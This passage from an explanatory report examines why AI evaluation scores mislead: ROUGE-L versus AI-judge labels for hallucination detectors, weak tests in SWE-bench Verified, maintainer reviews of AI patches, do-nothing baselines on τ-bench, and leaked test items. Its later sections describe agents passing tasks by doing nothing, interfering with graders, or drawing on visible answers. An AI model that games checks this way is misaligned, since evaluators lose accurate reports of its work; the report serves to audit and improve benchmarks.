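| ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cut-off | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

Only one set of whole numbers fits these figures. People considered 70 of the 200 answers wrong, and each grader caught 67 of them. But ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 right answers, while the judge rejected 24. (The text of *The Illusion of Progress* says that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, which contradicts its own table.)

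The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the 200 answers are not a random sample. The counts imply that there were between 76 and 130 of these disagreements, which probably make ROUGE-L look worse than it is on ordinary answers. Across all of Mistral's answers on the three tests, the AI judge agreed with 63% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, whereas people agreed with 40% in the chosen sample.

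The judge's precision of 0.736 is a second limitation, since about a quarter of the answers it labeled wrong were right. We can estimate how much this matters. Let u be the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong, and v the share of answers labeled right that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores,

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u − v) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

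In this sample, u − v is 0.71 for the judge and 0.31 for ROUGE-L. If their mistakes were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.71 under the judge and 0.59 under ROUGE-L. Most of the detectors instead scored higher under ROUGE-L, which is good evidence that ROUGE-L's mistakes are related to what the detectors measure.

### The size of the fall

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports drops of up to 45.9%. The largest drop is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 26.8 points, or 31.5% of the old value. The 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the *new* value.

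| Detector, model and test | ROUGE-L | AI judge | Points | Share of old value | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.584 | −26.8 | −31.5% | −45.9% |
| eRank, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.925 | 0.678 | −24.7 | −26.7% | −36.4% |
| EigenScore, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.873 | 0.669 | −20.4 | −23.4% | −30.4% |
| eRank, Llama, NQ-Open | 0.825 | 0.632 | −19.3 | −23.4% | −30.6% |
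| Semantic entropy, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.836 | 0.729 | −10.7 | −12.8% | −14.7% |
| LN-Entropy, Llama, NQ-Open | 0.521 | 0.605 | +8.4 | +16.1% | +13.9% |
| Semantic entropy, Llama, TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.832 | +6.3 | +8.2% | +7.6% |
| Perplexity, Llama, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 | +5.6 | +7.6% | +7.2% |

Dividing the change by the new value makes every fall look larger and every rise smaller. A drop from 0.9 to 0.4, for example, would become a fall of 125%. Another table in *The Illusion of Progress* divides by the old value, so eRank's average fall on Llama appears as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in the other.

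Neither percentage suits AUROC well, because a useless detector scores 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank from 35.2 points to 8.4, a loss of 76%. The published 45.9% is a miscalculated relative fall, but it doesn't exaggerate how much of the detector's apparent usefulness disappeared. Points are the safest unit here, as long as the reader knows that guessing scores 0.5. If the judge's mistakes were random and as frequent as in the sample of 200, perplexity's true AUROC would be about 0.62, and the fall would be 23 points instead of 27.

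The headline case is also far from typical. With no examples in the prompt, scores rose in eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and test, seven of them on Llama. Averaged over detectors and tests, the fall was about 12 points on Mistral and 2 on Llama. When the prompt included five questions with very short answers, the average fall was 8 points on Mistral, and Llama's average didn't change.

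The ranking of the detectors changed too. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank was first of the six under ROUGE-L and semantic entropy was fourth, but semantic entropy was first under the judge.

Both measurements used the same questions, answers and detectors, and both graders were supposed to identify factually correct answers, so the changes come from labeling errors. The same errors made the language model itself look much worse. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge.

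### Why answer length does so well

ROUGE-L rejects most long answers when the reference is short, so anything that increases with length can predict its labels. Ranking Mistral's NQ-Open answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE-L, better than all six detectors, but 0.634 under the judge. *The Illusion of Progress* also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information, and an AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

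Several detectors seem to partly measure answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Perplexity's was 0.84 on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, where longer answers tended to have *lower* perplexity. Since ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinations, we would expect perplexity's AUROC on Mistral to be below 0.5, but it was 0.852. *The Illusion of Progress* reports no AUROC below 0.5, so it probably reversed a detector's ranking wherever that gave a higher score. If so, the 0.852 behind the headline result came from treating low perplexity, rather than the usual high perplexity, as the sign of hallucination.

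However, length does contain some information about correctness. With the judge's labels and examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 across the three tests, compared with 0.635 for perplexity, 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. One reason may be that a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong. A model may also add false details to support its first mistake. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate of one model rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. The detectors' scores nevertheless showed no consistent dependence on length, so a detector does not necessarily just measure length.

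Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. They tested eight detection methods with seven graders and checked the graders against human labels for 450 answers. Length was competitive with the detection methods under most word-overlap graders but ranked last under AI judges. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, which may explain why length did better in one than in the other.

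They also found that ROUGE-L can be partly repaired by requiring the answer to contain every word of the reference in the right order and ignoring the answer's length. This version agreed with people better than the other word-overlap graders they tried did, though not as well as AI judges did. In the tunnel example, it would correctly reject "11 kilometers" but still wrongly reject "12 km". A model could also exploit it by listing several possible answers.

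A detector's developer can check for a length effect by measuring the correlation between its score and answer length, before and after taking correctness into account. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on the first word or word fragment of an answer. On PopQA, correlations between −0.13 and −0.16 shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04, so nearly all of the link arose because wrong answers were longer and got lower confidence scores. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

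### Systems that look up documents

Many automatic metrics exist for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up documents before answering. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from four software libraries with human ratings of answers to 96 French questions about a telecommunications business. Two evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

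METEOR, an older word-overlap metric, correlated surprisingly well with the ratings. RAGChecker, which splits answers into claims and compares them with a reference, correlated very strongly. Metrics that did not use the reference answer correlated only weakly. METEOR's good result doesn't contradict the poor one for ROUGE-L, because Brabant used the full range of scores without a cut-off. Even ROUGE-L ranked answers fairly well in *The Illusion of Progress* when the 0.3 cut-off was not applied. Its AUROC against the judge's labels was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, higher than four alternative metrics achieved.

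Brabant's confidence intervals are wide because he used only 96 questions. He also notes that all the answers came from one system, which is a more serious problem. A metric that measured only how easy each question is would correlate with the human ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers. But it would give every system the same score and be useless for comparing them. He recommends testing metrics on at least two systems.

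*ragR* (2026) found closer agreement between an AI judge and people. In three experiments with 30 questions each, the judge's average score was within 0.09 of the average human score in ten of twelve comparisons. In two of the experiments, though, the human annotators rated every answer fully relevant. A judge that gave everything full marks for relevance would have matched them perfectly, so those two experiments can't show whether the judge would notice an irrelevant answer.

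Human judgements can also favor a metric if people make them using that metric's procedure. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its metric, Q-CARE, agrees with people better than four existing metrics do on 320 questions. The annotators followed Q-CARE's procedure, splitting questions into sub-questions and answers into claims, so they judged answers by its definition of a good answer. Q-CARE checks whether the retrieved documents support each claim, so an answer that repeats an error in a document would pass.

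### Newer tests of detectors

Newer work relies less on word overlap. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets and uses GPT-4o mini to label the answers. A detector's performance depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers, so an AUROC from one test is weak evidence of how well the detector will do elsewhere.

Using the same judge doesn't make the scores of different studies comparable. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, while *OpenHalDet* leaves refusals out. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included examples, so this choice determines how more than a fifth of its answers are labelled, or whether they are included at all. The choice changes what counts as success rather than correcting an error, since a user may well prefer a refusal to a false answer.

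Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched right and wrong answers by word count to remove the advantage of length. Length alone then gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53, while perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91. But a model had created the wrong answers by inserting an unsupported detail, such as a different name or date. On 875 real answers from RAGTruth with human labels, perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.584.

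Perplexity can also fail when a system retrieves too little. With one passage per question, its AUROC for Qwen 2.5 14B on SQuAD was 0.20, so it usually gave supported answers a higher risk score than unsupported ones. Only seven of those 100 answers were supported, which makes the figure very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% interval was below 0.4. With two passages, the AUROC was 0.76. When the passage lacks the needed fact, the model can answer fluently from its training, and its words then have a high probability whether or not the passage supports them.

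## When is work that passes the tests still wrong or unusable?

For many programming tasks, the grader can run the code and check what it does instead of comparing the answer with a reference text. Software tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a project may also reject code that works. Still, tests seem harder to satisfy by accident than word matching or an AI judge.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

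The best-known scores of this kind come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The original SWE-bench (2023) took 2,294 resolved issues, mostly bug reports and change requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these issues, with three reviewers for each, and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Of those, 231 come from Django, a framework for building websites.

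The system under test is an *agent*, a language model that uses tools over many steps. It gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others passed on the old code and should still pass; they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as right only if every test passes.

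The developers who originally fixed the issue wrote these tests to check their own fix. They had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix someone else might write.

Developers submit their own results to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries up to September 2025, 74 of them from companies. OpenAI stopped reporting its score on the benchmark in February 2026, partly because models had memorized some of the fixes and partly because some tests reject correct work. The benchmark is still useful for studying false acceptance, where tests pass incorrect work, because so many patches are public.

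### Writing tests that catch wrong fixes

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write stricter tests for the 500 problems. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the issue, the official fix and its tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases. It then looks for new tests that demand some detail of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
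2. A program traces which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and finds the ones that no test has run. The model writes tests for those lines.
3. The model writes up to two plausible but wrong variations on the official fix. This step is needed because a test can run a line of code without noticing that the result is wrong. Three language models vote on whether each variation really behaves differently from the official fix.
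4. If a wrong variation passes all the tests so far, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a variation that behaves exactly like the official fix fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

Resolving one Django issue requires changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The password should go into an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the official fix first converts the password to text. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that leave out the conversion still pass, including one from the top-ranked agent. All 25 fail the new tests, which include a numeric password.

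The 30 best agents on the leaderboard produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 14.6 points on average. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The table also gives the scores under UTBoost, an older set of extra tests.

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS | Rank, original to SWE-ABS |
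|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 4 to 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 61.8% | 5 to 6 |

If all the old and new rejections are right, the original tests accepted 36% of the wrong or missing patches. Thirty agents attempted 500 problems each, and 6,143 of these 15,000 attempts were wrong or missing. The original tests rejected 3,959 of them and accepted the other 2,184. This error rate is lower than that of the LoCoMo judge, which accepted 63% of vague answers, but much higher than one would expect from a grader that runs the code.

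The 30 agents' scores fell by between 10.6 and 18.4 points, so subtracting the average fall from every score would not give the right order. The new ranks are not precise either, since the agent in fifth place solved one problem fewer than the agent in fourth.

Weaker agents lose fewer points because they have fewer accepted patches to lose. In a separate comparison of models with the same simple tools, Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and Llama 4 Scout from 8.0% to 5.6%. Opus lost 16.4 points, or 22% of its original score, while Scout lost only 2.4 points, but that was 30% of its score.

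Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches to see what kinds of mistakes the new tests catch. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one case, Django's "save as new" button should have depended only on whether a user may add records, but the agent's patch also required permission to change existing ones. The original tests missed the mistake because they didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

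### How the gap depends on the auditor

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already used GPT-4o to write extra tests for the same 500 problems. One problem, from a charting library, requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test removes data from both variables at once. A patch that passed this test stops with an error on the UTBoost test, which removes data from only one variable.

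UTBoost found 26 problems whose tests were too weak. Agents had produced 584 patches that passed the original tests for these problems, and 92 of them failed when UTBoost added more tests. UTBoost also found a bug in the code that reads the test results. The code couldn't handle a result printed over two lines, so it sometimes read a comment as a test name. Fixing the bug exposed more wrong patches, bringing the total to 169.

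UTBoost's tests, however, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 newer patches. They lowered the top agent's score by one point, while SWE-ABS lowered it by 16.6. An auditor who had used only UTBoost could have concluded that the leaderboard was almost right.

Most of the difference between the two methods seems to come from SWE-ABS's first step. The tests from that step lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests for lines that no test had run brought this to 11.3, and using the wrong variations brought it to 14.6. The first step used a newer model than UTBoost and showed the model the official fix, which UTBoost's test writer did not see. We can't tell from the published comparison how much each difference contributed.

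The size of the fall depends on the model, even when the method stays the same. On a random 50 of the problems, the average fall was 19.4 points with GPT-5 and 15.9 with GLM-4.7. The tests are fairly cheap, at about $2.50 per problem, or $1,250 for all 500.

Harder problems don't necessarily have better tests. The best agent had scored only 45.9% on the full SWE-bench Pro set, yet the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 problems from it. At least one agent had apparently solved each of those 150, so the fall on the full set may be smaller.

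SWE-ABS found at least one wrongly accepted patch for 251 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but it was counting problems that were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. A clear and solvable problem can still have tests that miss mistakes.

### Do the stricter tests reject correct work?

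Stricter tests can lower a score just because they are unfair. SWE-ABS therefore checked the new tests for all 500 problems by hand and found that 53 problems had tests that required some feature of the official fix. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The official fix happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every fix to do the same, although a fix only had to stop the crash to resolve the issue.

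The researchers repaired the tests for these 53 problems, and the results above use the repaired versions. When they left out all the new tests for these problems, the number of rejected patches dropped from 2,184 to 1,683, and the average fall shrank from 14.6 points to 11.2.

The 53 repaired problems still account for 501 rejections, or 9.5 per problem, compared with 3.8 for the other 447. Some of the repaired tests may still be too strict. Or these problems may have many tricky cases, which would lead to both more mistakes by agents and more overly specific tests.

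The researchers describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of problems that had an unfair test before the repair. Correcting a score requires a different figure, the share of right patches that the tests reject.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) later rechecked 90 Django patches that had passed the original tests, of which SWE-ABS had labeled 60 wrong and 30 correct. AI agents and the three researchers checked every label against written rules. Eight of the patches labeled wrong turned out to be correct, and most of these had been mislabeled because a test required something like a particular function name or message. Three of the patches labeled correct turned out to be wrong because they failed on an input that no test included.

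About 13% of the rejections were mistaken, as were 10% of the acceptances (3 of 30). Since there are four times as many accepted patches as rejected ones, SWE-ABS could be undercounting wrong patches. The sample of 30 is too small to be sure, especially since it came only from problems where the new tests had rejected at least one patch.

The same study raises a more serious doubt, because a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still do what the issue asked. For the 52 patches that SWE-ABS had rejected and that were still labeled wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the issue required the behavior that each failing test checked. It judged the behavior to be required for 6 patches, not required for 32 and unclear for 14. We can apply these proportions to the average fall of 14.6 points.

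| Rejections that count | Share of the 60 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60 of 60 | 14.6 points |
| Those whose label survived the check | 52 of 60 | 12.6 points |
| Those where the issue requires the behavior or is unclear | 20 of 60 | 4.9 points |
| Those where the issue clearly requires the behavior | 6 of 60 | 1.5 points |

These figures are rough. The sample contains only Django patches, one per problem, and leaves out any wrong patches that the new tests also accept. No person has redone the model's judgments, and the model was not blind to the study's overall results. Still, the table shows that much of the fall may depend on what counts as success. Tests that go beyond the issue are unfair if a fix only has to do what the issue asked, but fair if it has to be as robust as the fix the project adopted, which is a higher standard than the issue sets out.

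The password example is a borderline case. As *SWE-ABS* summarizes it, the issue doesn't mention passwords that are numbers. A careful programmer would probably convert the password anyway, and a user with a numeric password would want it to work.

Shen and colleagues made these checks to test AI reviewers, which many software teams now use to review patches. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product has an AI review every change. Claude Opus 5.5 could read the project and run its own tests. At its highest effort setting in the study, it accepted 25 of the 55 patches finally labeled wrong and 33 of the 35 labeled correct. In the terms used for AI judges, f was 0.45 and s was 0.94. The reviewers were best at catching wrong patches when the issue clearly required the tested behavior, so some of the 25 acceptances may have been reasonable.

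### What maintainers would accept

A patch can also do everything the issue asks and still be unusable, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. The project's *maintainers* decide this when they review proposed changes and either merge them into the code or ask for revisions.

In a study from March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had done so for only one of the 27 problems involved, and METR counted all patches that had failed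 the tests as unacceptable.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written for the same problems, without being told who had written which. All 47 had already been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). This suggests that whether a patch is accepted depends partly on who reviews it and when. The study's conditions may also have lowered the acceptance rate, because the issues were old and the maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change.

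If maintainers turn down a third of the patches that were good enough to merge, then some of their rejections of AI patches must also be noise. METR adjusts for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by the human one:

adjusted score = share accepted by maintainers / 0.68

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch.

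The models' scores from maintainers were on average 34.9 points lower than their scores from the tests before the adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. These two gaps imply that the tests accepted about 57.6% of the models' attempts and the maintainers about 22.7%. Dividing 22.7% by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of 33.4%, which is 24.2 points below 57.6%. So about 42% of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged, even after allowing for noise. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

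METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but calculates it as if the 68% were exact. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The next table shows how much the gap depends on this figure.

| Human patches accepted | Adjusted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| 80% | 28.4% | 29.2 points |
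| 68% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |
| 54% | 42.0% | 15.6 points |

The gap is clearly above zero in every row, so METR's main conclusion holds, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the standard error suggests. The baseline could also be too high, because maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches as code already in their project and accepted them too readily. In that case, the true gap would be smaller.

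The gap exists mostly because the maintainers and the tests apply different standards of success. The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Better tests could have caught only the first two kinds of problem. The reasons varied by model. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

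A looser standard makes the gap smaller. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted such patches as passing, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Adjusting for the human result, by dividing the AI patches' pass rate under this looser standard by 0.85, would reduce the gap further, to about 18 points.

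The agents also had only one attempt. When a human developer's patch needs work, a reviewer usually comments on it and the developer revises it, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models because projects normally ask for tests.

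The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted maintainer scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Newer models and stricter standards

The newest model in METR's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, and METR notes that later models may do better. The closest test of later models is FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues published for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and decided what they would require before merging a solution. Software tests, automatic checks and an AI judge apply these requirements. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

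In June 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Since each set contains the next, these scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. One could therefore report either 13.4% or 87% for the same model under the same rules by choosing a different third of the tasks.

Some of the essential requirements have nothing to do with what the program does. One task asks for a new function that prints all warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is identical, but the solution fails. The maintainer objects that if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, the first line of a warning would go to a different place from the rest.

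We can't tell from FrontierCode's scores whether the gap METR measured has closed, because the tasks are harder, the requirements are different, and maintainers set the rules but don't review each solution. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent leakage, so outsiders cannot easily check its claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading tests. The rules have also changed since June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version gives zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions on the internet. Finding out directly whether the gap has closed would require maintainers to review newer models' patches for the same 95 problems.

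*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) separates the two standards more cleanly by giving each task one set of tests for whether the code works and another for requirements taken from real reviewers' comments. Of the 644 working repairs that four language models produced, 221 (34%) broke the reviewers' requirements. A developer could report both scores, and readers could choose the one that fits their purpose.

### What an agent scores by doing nothing

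An agent can pass some tests without producing any work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from τ-bench, where agents handle requests from airline and shop customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse these, but the grader checks only that the customer database is unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply to every request also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks.

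An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. If a developer published only the 35%, readers could not tell that an agent doing nothing scores higher.

The score of an agent that does nothing is called a *do-nothing baseline*. Subtracting it from other scores would be wrong, because a working agent can fail the impossible tasks by making a change it should have refused. If b is the share of tasks that an idle agent passes, k the share of those that the tested agent passes, and q the share of the remaining tasks that it passes, then

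score = b × k + (1 − b) × q

With b = 0.38, the GPT-4o agent could have scored 35% by correctly handling half the impossible requests and 26% of the others, or 90% of the impossible requests and only about 1% of the others. The simplest remedy is to report k and q separately. A better grader would also check whether the agent told the customer why it was refusing.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is organized around two conditions. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability it is meant to test, and the grader should accept a result only if the agent has done the task. Of the ten well-known tests they examined, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

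Several of the faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified. KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics processors and tests them on random numbers that always have the same shape and layout. According to the checklist paper, this overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, includes an attack that works by making a database pause. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points.

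Other tests let an agent interfere with the grading, so even a perfect score may not reflect any work. An auditor can look for such flaws before testing a real agent by running several agents that are useless in different ways. On τ-bench, for example, an agent that replies with the entire database passes a few tasks that an agent that does nothing fails, because the grader only searches the reply for the right text. It would score 40% on the airline tasks, compared with 38% for the agent that does nothing.

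An agent that does nothing scores zero on SWE-bench Verified, because every problem includes at least one test that fails until the code changes. But this doesn't stop plausible wrong patches, the kind SWE-ABS looked for, from passing. To find those, an auditor needs wrong answers made to be as convincing as possible.

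## How do leaked test items raise a score, and how can leakage be found?

A system can also pass a test because it was exposed to the questions or their answers beforehand. Its answers are then correct, so the grader may make no mistakes, and an auditor who checked every verdict would find no grading errors.

Information about a test can reach a score by four routes:

1. The text that a language model learned from contains the test questions, often with their answers.
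2. That text contains the same questions in other words or in another language.
3. The system can see the answer while it works, for example in the task description or in an error message.
4. The developer keeps changing the system and keeps whatever scores best on the test. The model may never see the questions in training, but the developer's choices depend on them.

For the first three routes, let e be the share of questions that leaked, and g the amount by which the leak raises the system's success rate on those questions. Then

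increase in score = e × g

Suppose 30% of a test's questions leaked, and the leak raises a system's success rate on them from 50% to 80%. Its overall score goes up by 9 points. A stronger system that would have answered 95% of the leaked questions correctly anyway can gain at most 1.5 points. Most methods for finding leakage estimate the share of questions that leaked, or only show that it is above zero. Estimating the gain on those questions is harder, because it requires knowing how the system would have done without the leak.

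### Reworded questions in the training data of Soofi S

Soofi S is an open German and English language model that a German research consortium released in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's training data source by source. One source, a collection called QA-base, made up about 0.05% of the data for the later part of training. It was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 standard tests.

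According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), QA-base also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a science test, in English and in machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that the consortium used in its evaluation. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the test, labels all of GPQA "train", although all of it is test material. The consortium's software chose questions by that label, so it included them. People outside the consortium noticed the mistake in the published data. An audit then found the same mistake with three other tests, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

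The consortium replied on July 24. It dropped GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the overall results of all 16 models, but their order did not change. Some participants argued that the incident shows the value of open data. They have a point, because outsiders could not have searched the training data if the consortium had published only the model.

It is much less clear how many points the leak added. During training, the model's GPQA score rose gradually from 32.3% (64 right answers) to 43.4% (86). The rise looked like the progress on other tests, so a developer watching for sudden jumps would have missed the leak. The leak could account for anywhere from none to all of the 22 additional right answers. Droste and colleagues attribute the good result mainly to the reasoning-heavy data used later in training.

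Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano is a natural comparison for Soofi S because it has the same architecture but different training data. Soofi S leads it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1.8 points on the English average, which leaves GPQA out. The difference of about 8 points need not come from leakage. Soofi S's lead varies widely between tests, from +16.8 points on a set of mathematics problems to −7.1 on a programming test, so a lead of 9.6 is not unusual. Nemotron may also have had some exposure to test material, since its training data includes artificial questions modeled on standard tests.

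A controlled experiment can measure g directly, by training the same model with and without the leaked questions. *Soft contamination* reports gains of up to 22 points from training on questions that mean the same as the test questions. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test to the web text used to train their models. Neither experiment gives a figure for Soofi S. The gain presumably depends on how often a model meets the questions and how much other text it reads. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained is also only about a ninetieth the size of Soofi S.

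### Answers in view during the test

The original SWE-bench, the larger set behind SWE-bench Verified, is an early example of a benchmark with visible answers. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the fixes of SWE-agent with GPT-4, which topped the public leaderboard at the time and had apparently resolved 286 of 2,294 issues, or 12.47%. The paper lowered this rate to 3.97%. Leaked solutions account for less than half of the fall, though people often attribute all of it to them.

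| Fixes counted | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All that the leaderboard counted | 286 | 12.47% |
| Without 35 whose logs did not confirm that every test passed | 251 | 10.94% |
| Also without 82 whose solution stood in the issue or its comments | 169 | 7.37% |
| Also without 78 that passed only because the tests were weak | 91 | 3.97% |

The 82 leaked solutions account for 3.6 points of the 8.5-point drop. Aleithan and colleagues also report a score of 5.49%, which they get by excluding the leaked and weakly tested fixes but still counting the 35 unconfirmed ones.

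Even 3.6 points is probably an overestimate. Counting all 82 fixes as failures assumes that the agent could not have found any of them on its own. Aleithan and colleagues also count solutions that appeared only in the comments, because they understand that the model receives the comments along with the issue. OpenAI says the model gets only the issue text and the code. If this agent ran that way, it never saw some of the 82 solutions.

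Removing the 82 fixes also partly changes what counts as success. People who report a bug sometimes suggest a repair, and applying it correctly is part of a programmer's work. Jarmak (2026) holds in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a pass supports a claim about ability only if the solution is independent of anything the system saw before or during the task. On that view, the fixes should be removed. They can stay if the claim is only that the agent can deal with issues as users write them.

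Leaked answers can also hide a real difference. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) tested whether AI agents recover better from a rejected request when the error message includes the repair in machine-readable form. Other agents got a plain-English explanation that was supposed to leave the repair out. The tasks involved converting recipes under unusual rules, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes. In an early version of the experiment, the two kinds of message worked about equally well because answers had leaked into the explanations. After Canedo removed the leaked answers, the machine-readable repairs raised the success rates of two Claude models by 37 and 40 percentage points. Each figure is imprecise because it compares two groups of 30 attempts at the same ten tasks.

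This route is the easiest to check, since an auditor can read everything the system receives. Besides the agent that does nothing, the auditor can also run a program that only copies text from the task into its answer. If the program passes a task, the text it copied contained the answer. It will miss answers that need a small change before they work, so somebody still has to search the instructions, files and error messages for the reference solution.

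### Tuning to the test

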